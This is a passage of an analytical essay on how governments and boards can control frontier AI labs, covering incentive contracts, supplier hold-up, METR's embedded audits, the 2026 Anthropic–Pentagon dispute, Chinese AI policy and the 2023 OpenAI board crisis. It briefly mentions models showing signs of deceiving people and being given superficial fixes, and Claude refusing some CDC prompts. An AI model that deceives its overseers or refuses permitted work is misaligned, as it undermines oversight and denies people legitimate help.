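Holmström and Milgrom concluded that a principal in this position may do best to reward the measurable task weakly, or to pay a flat fee. For AI, that would mean steady funding with no bonus for speed. A government two months ahead of its rival would find this hard to accept, because it wants the lab to hurry. A two-year lead would let it accept these terms, so a long lead helps with this problem, provided that officials rewrite the contracts they signed when the race was close.

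The result depends on the two tasks competing for the same effort. If the lab can hire more people, a larger milestone payment need not reduce safety work, although experienced researchers and computing power are scarce. And if safety work makes models more capable, as Miles Brundage suspected it sometimes does, paying for capability can increase safety work too. This is probably true of work that gets a model to follow its user's instructions, since customers notice when it doesn't. The Harrises thought it was untrue of the research that matters most. In their view, labs use today's control techniques mostly to protect their brands, and the market does not reward research on controlling superintelligence. They wanted the government to pay for much of that research.

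One of their interviewees, another former OpenAI researcher, described the lab's incentives much as the toy case does. Stressing that it was only a guess, the researcher said OpenAI's leaders expected at most a light penalty for bad security, whereas strengthening it might make them lose the race.

Penalties for accidents could replace payments for care. In the toy case, doubling the lab's own stake in safety, from 8√*s* to 16√*s*, brings safety effort back to 4 units even with the higher milestone payment. But a company cannot lose more than it is worth, and the worst accidents these writers have in mind would leave no one alive to enforce a penalty.

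### Dependence on one supplier

Suppose two labs each offer a government agency their model for $2 billion a year. The agency picks one, rewrites its software around the model, trains its staff and moves its classified data. Switching to the other lab would now cost $3 billion on top of that lab's fee. When the contract comes up for renewal, the first lab can ask for almost $5 billion for the next year, and the agency will still save money by staying. Economists call this hold-up, and it can happen even when the original competition was fair.

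The lab may want something other than money, such as lighter testing, permission to sell the same model elsewhere, or a say in how the armed forces use it, which was at issue in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. A government usually responds to an uncooperative supplier by threatening to switch to another, but the lab will not believe the threat if the next-best model is much worse.

To reduce racing, Armstrong and colleagues favoured mergers between teams, and Aschenbrenner expected the leading American labs to combine. But the government's bargaining power over a lab comes largely from that lab's domestic rivals, and each merger removes a rival. This is a problem for the single-leader argument, because mergers that make the race less dangerous also make the winner harder to control.

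A government can keep several suppliers. In July 2025 the US Defense Department signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. NASA did something similar when it paid private companies to develop cargo spacecraft for the International Space Station. It dropped one, Rocketplane Kistler, in 2007 for missing financial milestones and replaced it with Orbital Sciences the next year. NASA also had the advantage that anyone can see whether a spacecraft has reached the station.

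The government can also hold up a lab. Once a lab has built a high-security data centre for the government, officials can push the price down because few other customers would pay extra for such a facility. A lab that foresees this will build less or ask for a guarantee first. The Harrises recommended that the state start security work early because much of it takes months or years. A company is unlikely to begin such work on a promise that the next administration might drop.

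### Five forms of a national AI project

How far a government can direct a lab depends partly on the legal relationship between them. The Harrises mentioned nationalisation, contracts and arm's-length incentives but did not choose between them. Barnett and Scher (2025) also left much of this open in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Their roughly 400 research questions include how a national project could bring in existing labs and what can be learned from earlier public-private partnerships in national security. They saw the centralised ability to put safeguards in place as an advantage of a national project, but still rated the risk of such a project losing control of AI as high.

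| Form | Problem it eases most | What remains, or moves inside the state |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase contract | Hold-up, while several labs compete | Officials pay for milestones and cannot see care |
| Public-private partnership | Hidden information | Officials who oversee the project also want it to succeed |
| Government-owned, contractor-operated site | Hold-up over buildings, computers and weights | An agency has to supervise the operator's daily work |
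| Compulsion under the Defense Production Act | Refusal to supply | The state can order delivery but not diligence |
| Nationalisation | Bargaining with outside owners | The lab's director becomes an agent of the state |

A purchase contract is the simplest arrangement, and it suits goods that a buyer can inspect on delivery. A partnership, in which the state shares the costs and may sit on the board, lets officials see much more of the work. But it also gives them a stake in the project's success, and an official who has spent two years defending its budget may be reluctant to announce that its model is unsafe.

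Under the third arrangement, the government owns the site and the equipment, and a contractor supplies the management and staff. America's nuclear weapons laboratories work this way. The University of California ran Los Alamos alone from 1943 until 2006, when a consortium that included the university and the engineering company Bechtel took over. The government changed the operator without rebuilding the laboratory. If an AI project were set up this way, the government could replace its managers and keep the model weights.

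A government that owned a lab would still have trouble seeing how carefully the lab's managers worked. In February 2014 a drum of nuclear waste burst in an underground store in New Mexico because workers at Los Alamos had packed it with the wrong absorbent. The US government owned the laboratory and had officials on site, but it learned of the mistake only when the drum burst. It then cut the operator's fee for the year by about 90 per cent.

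The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to accept government orders and prioritize them over other customers'. This eases hold-up, since the lab cannot simply refuse to supply. The government can also use the act to collect information. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 invoked it to make labs report their largest training runs and the results of their safety tests, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Compulsion works well for a product that already exists, but an order to search hard for a model's faults is difficult to enforce when the people searching would rather not find any.

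Nationalisation is the most far-reaching option, and one lab researcher took Jeremie Harris aside during a visit to ask the consultants to recommend it. The state would no longer have to bargain with shareholders, but it would have to persuade the staff to stay. A senior researcher told the Harrises that well over half of the researchers at frontier labs were born abroad, and many might fail or refuse the security checks. Researchers who left would take their knowledge with them, and other interviewees said an expert could pass on some insights in ten minutes.

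Government ownership does not make safety effort easier to observe either. In the toy case, *w* is a payment to a company. The director of a government laboratory may want a promotion, a larger budget or the president's attention, and may get them by reaching milestones early. The director then faces the same choice as the company, with a career at stake instead of revenue.

### Audits, embedded officials and whistleblowers

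A natural reply is that the state should monitor labs more closely. In the toy case, this would work if auditors could measure safety effort. The government could keep the milestone payment at 4 and pay the lab 2 for each unit of *s*. The lab would then lose only 2 for each unit it moved from capability to safety, so it would go back to 4 units of safety effort. How well this works in practice depends on how well auditors can measure that effort.

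Some evidence supports this. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models from February or earlier posed little risk through automated research, and found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support it. METR then expected the company to revise the public version. Competing labs are also willing to give the same outsider access. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the pilot assessment behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined the risks from AI agents that the companies use internally.

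Access then improved. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. According to a Japanese news report by Akinai Kanehiro (2026), an arrangement that began the next month gave six METR staff company hardware, office space and nearly the same use of internal systems as Anthropic's own risk team. Under the arrangement, Anthropic could not veto the publication of their risk analysis.

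A lab could still redact the evidence in an auditor's public report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. The evaluators were free to publish their main conclusions about risk and to disclose whether those conclusions depended on redacted material. Anthropic's reason is fair, since publishing research secrets would speed up the race. But under this arrangement the auditor learns more about the lab, while everyone else, including most officials, has to take the auditor's word. Government inspectors with security clearances could read the redacted parts, which is a good argument for having such inspectors. They would still face uncertainty, because much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations,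 and both METR and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to put it together.

SE Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too small, is too close to the company, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a research centre with some lab staff. Gyges thought that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify it. This seems too harsh on METR's reviews, in which METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic on important points. The objection about authority is much stronger, because an evaluator can report a problem but only Anthropic can decide to stop the training run.

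Amodei compared the embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, who often work alongside a bank's employees. Supervisors have legal powers that METR lacks, but even these may not be enough. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times the average for similar banks, according to a Federal Reserve review published that April. The supervisors had found many of the problems but had not made the bank fix them in time. Embedded officials therefore help most by uncovering hidden information, but someone above them still has to be willing to act against a company that the state may need.

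Whistleblowers can bypass both the lab's executives and its auditors. The Harrises wanted strong protection for researchers whose assessments differ from their managers' stated views, and a 2025 California law protects some frontier-lab employees who report catastrophic risks. Whistleblowing should work well for exposing a definite fact that managers are hiding, such as a skipped test or the two security flaws at OpenAI. It works less well for a general lack of effort, because an employee can hardly report that a hundred colleagues were each a little less thorough than they might have been.

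Auditors have a similar difficulty because they usually measure indicators of safety effort, such as test results and completed reviews. Once money depends on those indicators, producing them competes with real safety work. Many lab insiders told the Harrises that they did not expect their leaders to act on signs that a model was deceiving people, especially under pressure to release it. Leaders in that position are tempted to apply a superficial fix and carry on. If the model then passes the test, a payment for passing rewards the superficial fix as much as a real one.

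A large training run needs many chips and a lot of electricity, so an inspector inside the data centre can find out whether one is under way. It is harder to tell whether researchers are studying the current model's faults or preparing to train the next one. A government could therefore be fairly confident that a lab had stopped training for six months, but much less confident that the lab had spent that time on safety.

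## How agencies and courts pull a leading state in different directions

A lab usually deals with more than one part of the government. The armed forces may want a model that refuses nothing, a regulator may want stronger safeguards, and a court may block either demand. Economists call this *common agency*, where several principals try to direct one agent and each sets its own rewards and penalties. Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston showed in 1986 that when the agent's effort is hidden, the principals generally do worse as a group acting separately than they would with a joint contract.

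The toy lab still has 10 units of effort to split between capability and safety, but inspectors can now measure both. The Pentagon pays the lab for capability effort, and a safety agency pays it for safety effort. The lab responds only to the difference between the two agencies' rates.

| Pentagon's rate | Safety agency's rate | Safety effort | Total payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 32 |
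| 6 | 4 | 4 | 52 |
| 6 | 6 | 10 | 60 |

In the second row, each agency has raised its rate by 2 to outbid the other. The lab does the same work as before, and the government pays 20 more for it. In the third row, the payments cancel out, so the lab does whatever it would have done without them. This lab prefers safety work and puts all its effort there, but one that cared more about its products could have put everything into capability. The economist Avinash Dixit used this kind of cancelling to explain why public agencies that answer to many authorities often have weak incentives.

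The two agencies would do better to agree on their rates, but they may need someone above them to enforce the agreement. In the United States that would normally be the president, and in 2026 the president and the Pentagon tried to act together against Anthropic.

### From talks to a blacklist

Anthropic had several customers in the government before its dispute with one of them. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of the dispute, based on mostly uncontested facts. Defence and intelligence agencies had used the company's Claude models since 2024. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, agreed to offer Claude to civilian agencies, Congress and the courts. The terms for the Pentagon's use of Claude always ruled out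 mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

In autumn 2025, during talks about a new deployment, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers did not foresee when they wrote existing law. On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk and shut it out of defence work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. The first threat implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security, and the second that it is essential. But Hegseth made both threats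 at the same meeting, so they are better evidence of hard bargaining than of a divided government.

Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no military contractor could conduct "any commercial activity" with the company. On 3 March he designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. Section 3252 of the US code on the armed forces covers the risk that an adversary will sabotage military systems. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 defines the risk more broadly.

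The next morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, emailed him about the latest draft contract, saying, "I think we are very close here." Two days earlier Michael had written the memorandum that called Anthropic an unacceptable threat. Lin saw "two separate courses of action" within the government, one of negotiation and one of punishment, and concluded that the Pentagon wanted to make an example of a company that had criticised it in public. Under Allison's bargaining model, we would look for rival officials behind the two courses. But Michael took part in both, so this too may have been one side using threats and talks together.

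### What the other agencies did

Most agencies that used Claude obeyed the president quickly. The General Services Administration suspended access to it the same day, the Office of Personnel Management blocked it, and State Department staff were told to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". The Treasury followed the following Monday. This supports Krasner's view that departments comply when a president cares about a question and gives a clear order.

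On 26 March Judge Lin undid much of this with a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that restored the position before 27 February while the case continued. Agencies could use Claude again but did not have to. On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would provide Mythos, a new model, for defensive cybersecurity work, and it later gave government partners access. Lin cited news reports from around that time that the Office of Management and Budget was preparing rules for agencies to use Mythos, and that NASA and the National Security Agency had begun to deploy it. The National Security Agency is part of the Pentagon, so if the reports were right, part of the department that had declared Anthropic a security risk was adopting its newest model.

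The government gave the court no evidence to explain why it would work with a company it considered so dangerous. Its lawyers also argued that Anthropic needed no permanent injunction, partly because the company had not yet lost its federal contracts. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, reports that the Pentagon cancelled its own contracts in March, which does not fit well with that argument. But under both accounts, the rest of the government could keep working with Anthropic. According to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, Justice Department lawyers also told the court that military contractors could use Claude for other work, even though Hegseth had announced a much wider ban.

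Other agencies kept dealing with Anthropic at least until August. The injunction allowed them to, but it did not require anyone to try Mythos. Officials responsible for cybersecurity probably wanted a tool that was good at it, whatever Hegseth thought of its maker, and this disagreement changed what the state did.

In June Trump tried to set one rule for all the national security agencies. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires them to make sure that no company can disable an AI system they depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate this policy. But agency heads may grant exceptions for up to a year if they report them to two of the president's assistants within 30 days. One agency can therefore keep a supplier that another has dropped.

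Some disagreements went no further than public statements. Around the time of the memorandum, Vice President J. D. Vance spoke publicly about the need for safeguards on autonomous weapons, according to the advocacy group ARI's statement *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*. That sounds close to one of Anthropic's two conditions, but the Pentagon did not withdraw its designations.

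### Two laws and two rulings

Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the company could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it, that section 3252 did not cover Anthropic's conduct, and that the government had retaliated against protected speech. Her ruling struck down the designation under that law and Hegseth's ban on contractors, and stopped agencies from carrying out Trump's order. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

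A few days later the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told Axios that Anthropic was "back on the right side" and said "we trust Anthropic". Michael replied on X the next day that the company was still a supply-chain risk, as the Milwaukee Sun reported in *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*. Michael was right about the law, because the second designation was still in force and Lutnick had no power to lift it. The exchange did not change the policy, but a lab or a foreign government that listened only to Lutnick would have misjudged what the Pentagon was going to do.

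On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one. The majority found that the 2018 law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic might have no remote switch, but it shapes the behaviour of every new version of Claude in training, and the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions forever. The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. To that extent the courts were consistent, and the split arose because Congress had written two definitions of the same risk.

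The courts disagreed about motive. Lin thought the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, while the majority in Washington thought it had excluded the company for refusing a contract term. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that a supplier would now have to accept a defence secretary's demands or risk the same label. Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the court to grant the rehearing, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

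At the start of December 2026, the Pentagon could therefore legally exclude Claude while other agencies could use it. The theory of common agency predicts that such a split gives the agent room to choose, and Anthropic has kept both its restrictions. Divided government cannot explain why Anthropic refused Hegseth in February, before any court had taken its side, but it does help to explain how the company could hold out afterwards. Anthropic still says that the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon also had alternatives, since OpenAI announced an agreement with it within hours of the break.

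### The task force and the trade commission

On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's work on AI. Reports differ on who leads it. An Associated Press story in Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), names only Clayton as leader. Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, names Clayton and Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), as joint heads. Between them, the two reports list as members the vice president, the defence and Treasury secretaries, the head of the Office of Personnel Management, the former White House AI adviser David Sacks, and Emil Michael.

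The group answers to Trump and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles. It has 120 days, until 1 February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should be responsible for. Trump did not specify its powers (The News International, *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*, 2026).

Ferguson's own agency was already investigating the labs. It had begun looking into possible breaches of consumer protection law that summer, and in mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic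 said that the investigation could lead to significant costs and change how it designs its models.

One part of the government was thus penalising Anthropic for restricting its model, while another might penalise it for having too few safeguards. These pressures need not cancel out as they do in the toy case, because a lab can sell different versions to different customers. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that Claude refused some of its prompts. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with it to arrange suitable access. The Pentagon's demands and the FTC's would conflict directly only if they applied to the same model, or if meeting both required the same engineers.

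The task force could make policy more unified, since Michael and Ferguson now sit in one group and answer there to people who can overrule them both. In the toy case, someone with that power could tell both agencies to go back to the lower rates. But the task force's only known product is a report, and a report cannot withdraw a designation or a subpoena. Neither news report lists Lutnick as a member, so the quarrel of early September could happen again with one side outside the group. Unless Trump gives the group authority over its members' decisions, the labs will have one more body to persuade.

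### Ministries, provinces and labs in China

Research on China suggests that it is not a unitary actor either, even though one party governs it and no independent court can suspend its leaders' orders. In *Policy Making in China* (1988), a study of decisions about oil, coal and the Three Gorges Dam, Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg found that authority below the top leaders was split among ministries and provinces. Many of these had the same rank and so could not give one another orders. Officials had to build agreement project by project, and a body that disliked a plan could often delay it. Scholars call this system *fragmented authoritarianism*. Andrew Mertha argued in 2009 that activists, journalists and officials on the margins had also learned to use the divisions between agencies.

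China's rulemaking on generative AI fits this description. In April 2023 the country's internet regulator published a draft that would have made companies guarantee the accuracy of their training data. Seven agencies, including the state planning commission and the science and industry ministries, issued the final version in July. It required companies only to take effective steps to improve the quality of the data, and it exempted systems not offered to the public in China. These changes favoured industry, but the agencies argued in private, so outsiders have to infer which agency wanted what.

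Provinces also have their own interests. Many have subsidised AI companies and data centres in the hope of growth and tax revenue. In July 2025 Xi Jinping publicly asked whether every province needed to develop AI, computing power and new energy vehicles, which suggests that he did not fully control local investment.

The export controls that China proposed on 16 October 2026 affect all of these interests. Security officials have reason to keep advanced methods away from foreign rivals. The labs want customers abroad, and many of them publish their model weights to attract users. Cities that host the labs benefit when the labs grow. The draft lists 23 technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters, AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). It covers deploying restricted models overseas, but foreigners could still access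 them through websites, apps and programming interfaces. Technology that is already public is exempt, and open-source exports would get simpler licensing. Until the final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

The exemptions look like concessions to the labs, but they could also come from a single planner who wants to keep the best methods at home while foreigners come to depend on Chinese services. Kennedy's blockade fit both kinds of explanation too. The final list should help distinguish them. If the exemptions grow after companies and ministries comment, as they did in 2023, bargaining will be the more likely explanation.

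Fragmented authoritarianism describes ordinary policy better than it describes the few questions that the top leaders decide themselves. In 2020 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, needed permission to export its technology and applied to the city of Beijing's commerce bureau. Few observers can have thought that the bureau, rather than the top leaders, would settle a dispute between China and the United States. A decision to pause China's most advanced AI project would presumably go to Xi as well, but whether every province then stopped its own training runs would depend on the officials who had paid for the data centres.

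### Division by design and unity in emergencies

A constitutional lawyer could object that the American disputes show the system working as intended. James Madison defended the separation of powers in 1788 by writing, "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition." Courts and agencies may disagree, but the state reaches one binding decision after the last appeal, and until then the judges protect people from unlawful orders.

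That is a good defence of the courts, but it does not show that a state can act as one person within the time its lead allows. The two Anthropic rulings may face years of appeals, according to a WIRED report that Bot Mutiny cites, and Aschenbrenner's comfortable lead lasts two years. If a president ordered every American lab to stop training for six months, a lab could sue on the grounds that no law allowed the order and that the lab had received no hearing. Lin granted her first injunction 17 days after Anthropic filed its case. If another judge acted as quickly against a pause, training could resume within three weeks. Congress could reduce that risk by passing a law that clearly authorised the pause, but then the House and the Senate would both be veto players.

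States do pull together in emergencies. Three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress authorised the use of force with a single vote against. Judges also tend to defer more to the executive. In April 2026 the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the Pentagon's second designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, one reason the court gave was its reluctance to manage the supply of AI "during an active military conflict". But the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing the country's steel mills in 1952, during the Korean War. In the Anthropic case, the judges disagreed about whether the matter was urgent. The majority in Washington held that the need for speed excused the Pentagon from hearing the company first, while Lin found no urgency that could justify failing to do so.

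Agencies can keep quarrelling even in a war they all want to win. In 1942 economists at the War Production Board, a civilian agency, calculated that the American armed forces had ordered far more than industry could make. The Army's head of supply, General Brehon Somervell, rejected their analysis, and the services cut their plans only after months of argument. In May 1943, nearly eighteen months after Pearl Harbor, President Roosevelt set up an Office of War Mobilization with authority to settle disputes between agencies. As far as outsiders know, Trump's task force has no such authority.

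News of an emergency also has to reach a country's leaders before it can unite the government. In January 2020 the police in Wuhan reprimanded a doctor who had warned colleagues about a new virus, and local officials played down the danger for weeks. Once the central leadership recognised the outbreak, it locked down the city of 11 million within days. An AI accident that did visible damage might unite a government behind a pause just as quickly. But for the single-leader argument to hold, the pause would have to come earlier, when the measurements are still ambiguous and officials can reasonably disagree about whether there is an emergency.

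## Who controls an AI company: the OpenAI board crisis of 2023

Any order to pause training, whether from a government or the lab's own leaders, has to go through the people who control the lab. A company's charter names those people, but they may not win a dispute. On Friday 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI used its legal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. By the following Wednesday he had his job back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board.

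### Formal and real authority

The economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) offered a way to understand such reversals by distinguishing *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over decisions. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, they noted that shareholders have limited control over their board, that top executives may dominate the board, and that those executives often rubber-stamp their divisions' proposals.

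Formal and real authority differ mainly because of information. In their model, a board and a chief executive choose a project. The board has probability *E* of learning enough to judge the options, and the chief executive has probability *e*. If the board knows the options, it picks its own favourite. Otherwise, it accepts the chief executive's proposal, because a blind choice could be disastrous and their interests partly overlap. If neither knows the options, no project goes ahead. The chief executive therefore has real authority with probability *(1 − E) × e*. If *E* is 0.2 and *e* is 0.9, the chief executive's proposal goes through 72 per cent of the time and the board makes its own choice only 20 per cent of the time, although the board can overrule any proposal.

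A chief executive may also want to keep the board ignorant. Suppose a chief executive is informed 90 per cent of the time and expects to gain half as much from the board's favourite project as from the one he or she prefers. In the model, this chief executive does better by not helping the board learn more. Real authority also shifts downwards when the people at the top have too much to oversee or must decide in a hurry.

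Aghion and Tirole also considered boards that let an executive act and can step in afterwards. Such a board intervenes only when it expects the benefits to outweigh the drawbacks. Their examples of intervention include impeaching a president and taking over a company. The drawbacks are greater when subordinates can quit, and at OpenAI employees threatened to do so after the board had already acted.

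### Five days in November

OpenAI was then a nonprofit that controlled a commercial company, and the nonprofit's board owed its duty to the mission of making AGI benefit humanity. The nonprofit's bylaws let a majority of directors remove any director without warning or a formal meeting. Three directors had left earlier in 2023, leaving six, so four votes were enough to remove one.

Much of what is known about the directors' reasons comes from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who accused Altman and others of betraying its nonprofit mission. It went to trial in Oakland in spring 2026, and the witnesses included several people involved in the crisis, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Helen Toner, one of the four directors, testified that the process began when Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and also a director, told her of serious concerns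 about Altman, as Robertson and Lopatto (2026) reported from the courtroom. Sutskever wrote a 52-page document about Altman's behaviour at the board's request, according to Calcalist.

Altman learned of his dismissal on a video call at about noon on Friday, minutes before it took effect. OpenAI (2023) announced that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples. The board appointed Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive. It also removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as chairman but expected him to stay at the company. Brockman resigned within hours, and three senior researchers followed. Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, had received little notice.

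On Saturday the directors discussed bringing Altman back. They agreed in principle to resign but let a deadline pass without doing so. Investors, including Thrive Capital, were pressing for his return. Thrive was about to lead a share purchase that valued OpenAI at $86 billion.

Altman and Brockman came to the company's headquarters on Sunday to negotiate, with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as mediator. Murati wanted to rehire them. Altman had texted her during the crisis to ask whether things were moving in a good or bad direction, and she replied, "Sam this is very bad," according to evidence that Fortune (2026) described. On Sunday night the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the streaming company Twitch, and dozens of employees announced they were resigning.

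By Monday morning Microsoft had offered Altman and Brockman jobs leading a new AI research team. Staff then circulated a letter in which they threatened to resign unless the board did, and said Microsoft had promised jobs to everyone at OpenAI. Eventually 745 of about 770 employees signed it, including Sutskever, who publicly apologised for his part in the dismissal.

Late on Tuesday, the two sides reached what OpenAI called an "agreement in principle" (Fortune, 2023). Altman returned as chief executive under a board of three. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, became chairman, and Lawrence Summers, a former Treasury secretary, joined him. Adam D'Angelo was the only previous director to stay. Altman and Brockman did not get their board seats back, and Altman accepted an investigation into his conduct. In messages that OpenAI published at the end of the month, Altman told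 staff that the company had not lost a single employee, and Taylor welcomed Microsoft to the board as a non-voting observer.

### What each side could threaten

The directors could keep Altman out for as long as they held their seats, and could even let the company collapse. Toner reportedly told executives that letting it collapse might be consistent with OpenAI's mission. A nonprofit board can say this because its duty is to humanity, whereas an ordinary company's board hardly could. But a collapse would not have stopped the work, because the same people would have built much the same systems at Microsoft, with no nonprofit board above them.

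The employees threatened to leave together, which gave them leverage that a researcher quitting alone would not have had, because several hundred people moving at once would take most of the lab with them. The letter showed each signatory how many others were prepared to go, and Microsoft's offer let them leave without losing their income. Many also had money at stake in the share sale. Some may have signed for other reasons, since Toner said in 2024 that many employees feared retaliation if they did not support Altman. Nobody knows how many would actually have moved, and the directors could have found out only by refusing to resign.

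Microsoft had no vote on the nonprofit's board, but it supplied the computers on which OpenAI trained and ran its models, and it had a licence to much of the technology. Its investment was worth more if OpenAI survived, so its offer to hire OpenAI's staff was most useful as a threat. Altman told employees afterwards that Microsoft's leaders had been "ready to welcome all of us".

The directors also held talks about merging OpenAI with Anthropic. In a deposition, Sutskever called Anthropic's initial reaction "excitement", according to Drew, in *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*. The talks soon failed because of what Sutskever called practical obstacles. He also said that Toner had suggested the merger, which she disputed, Marketing AI Institute reported. Armstrong and colleagues recommended mergers to make a race less dangerous, but this one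 would have put OpenAI's staff under a rival's management, and the letter suggests that few would have stayed.

Suppose the directors thought that removing Altman was worth 20 units to OpenAI's mission and that the disruption would do 5 units of harm. They should then dismiss him. If nearly the whole staff prepares to leave after they do, the harm might rise to 80, and the directors should take him back even if their opinion of him hasn't changed. Sutskever's testimony fits this. He defended his role in the removal but said he hadn't wanted the company to be destroyed, according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*.

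The board's formal authority still gave it bargaining power. Altman could not lawfully return until the directors agreed, and in exchange they got the investigation, a seat for D'Angelo and Altman's exclusion from the board. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024, when the investigation ended.

### Why the board acted, and why it lost

A review by the law firm WilmerHale attributed Altman's dismissal to a breakdown of trust between him and the board. The firm interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. According to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024, it concluded that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety, security, finances or the pace of development. Many people had seen the dismissal as a failed attempt to restrain the company over safety, since OpenAI's unusual structure existed partly so that a board could restrain it, and Sutskever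 was known for worrying about the dangers of AI. The review is the best evidence against that interpretation.

OpenAI's new board commissioned that review and published only the summary, so some caution is reasonable. But the lawyers also made a finding that was inconvenient for Altman, that the old board's announcement had accurately stated its reasons. Testimony at the trial supports that finding. Toner attributed the decision to a pattern of behaviour involving "honesty and candor", rather than a single act. Murati said that Altman would tell one person one thing and another the opposite, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Sutskever had been thinking about his concerns for about a year, Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reported. He held a stake in OpenAI worth about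 $7 billion when he testified, so he had little financial reason to criticise the man running it.

Altman called his dismissal an "incredible betrayal" in court and said the directors had given him little explanation, according to Quartz (2026). His account is compatible with the other testimony, because the board may have had reasons but explained them badly.

A dispute about honesty therefore best explains the directors' motives, but the dispute had more to do with safety than WilmerHale's summary implies. Sutskever testified that Altman's behavior was "not conducive to any grand goal", and he counted building AGI safely among such goals, according to 93.5 The Lloyd. A board learns about safety tests mostly from the people it oversees. Toner learned from screenshots on Twitter that OpenAI had released ChatGPT, and she said in 2024 that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about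 the company's safety processes. If she was right, the directors could not have known when to order a pause.

The board also handled the dismissal poorly. WilmerHale found that it had acted within its powers but had rushed, without warning important stakeholders, making a full inquiry or letting Altman respond. The lawyers thought his conduct "did not mandate removal". Nadella called the episode "amateur city" and testified that he never got a clear account of what Altman had failed to be candid about. Murati had her own doubts about Altman, but the board lost her support within two days.

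A better-prepared board might have made Altman's dismissal last. Toner said in 2024 that the directors kept their plan secret because they expected Altman to do everything he could to stop them, and telling Microsoft in advance might well have alerted him. Still, the board could have given staff its evidence on the first afternoon and had a permanent successor ready. If that successor had promised to go ahead with the share sale, many employees would have had less reason to sign the letter.

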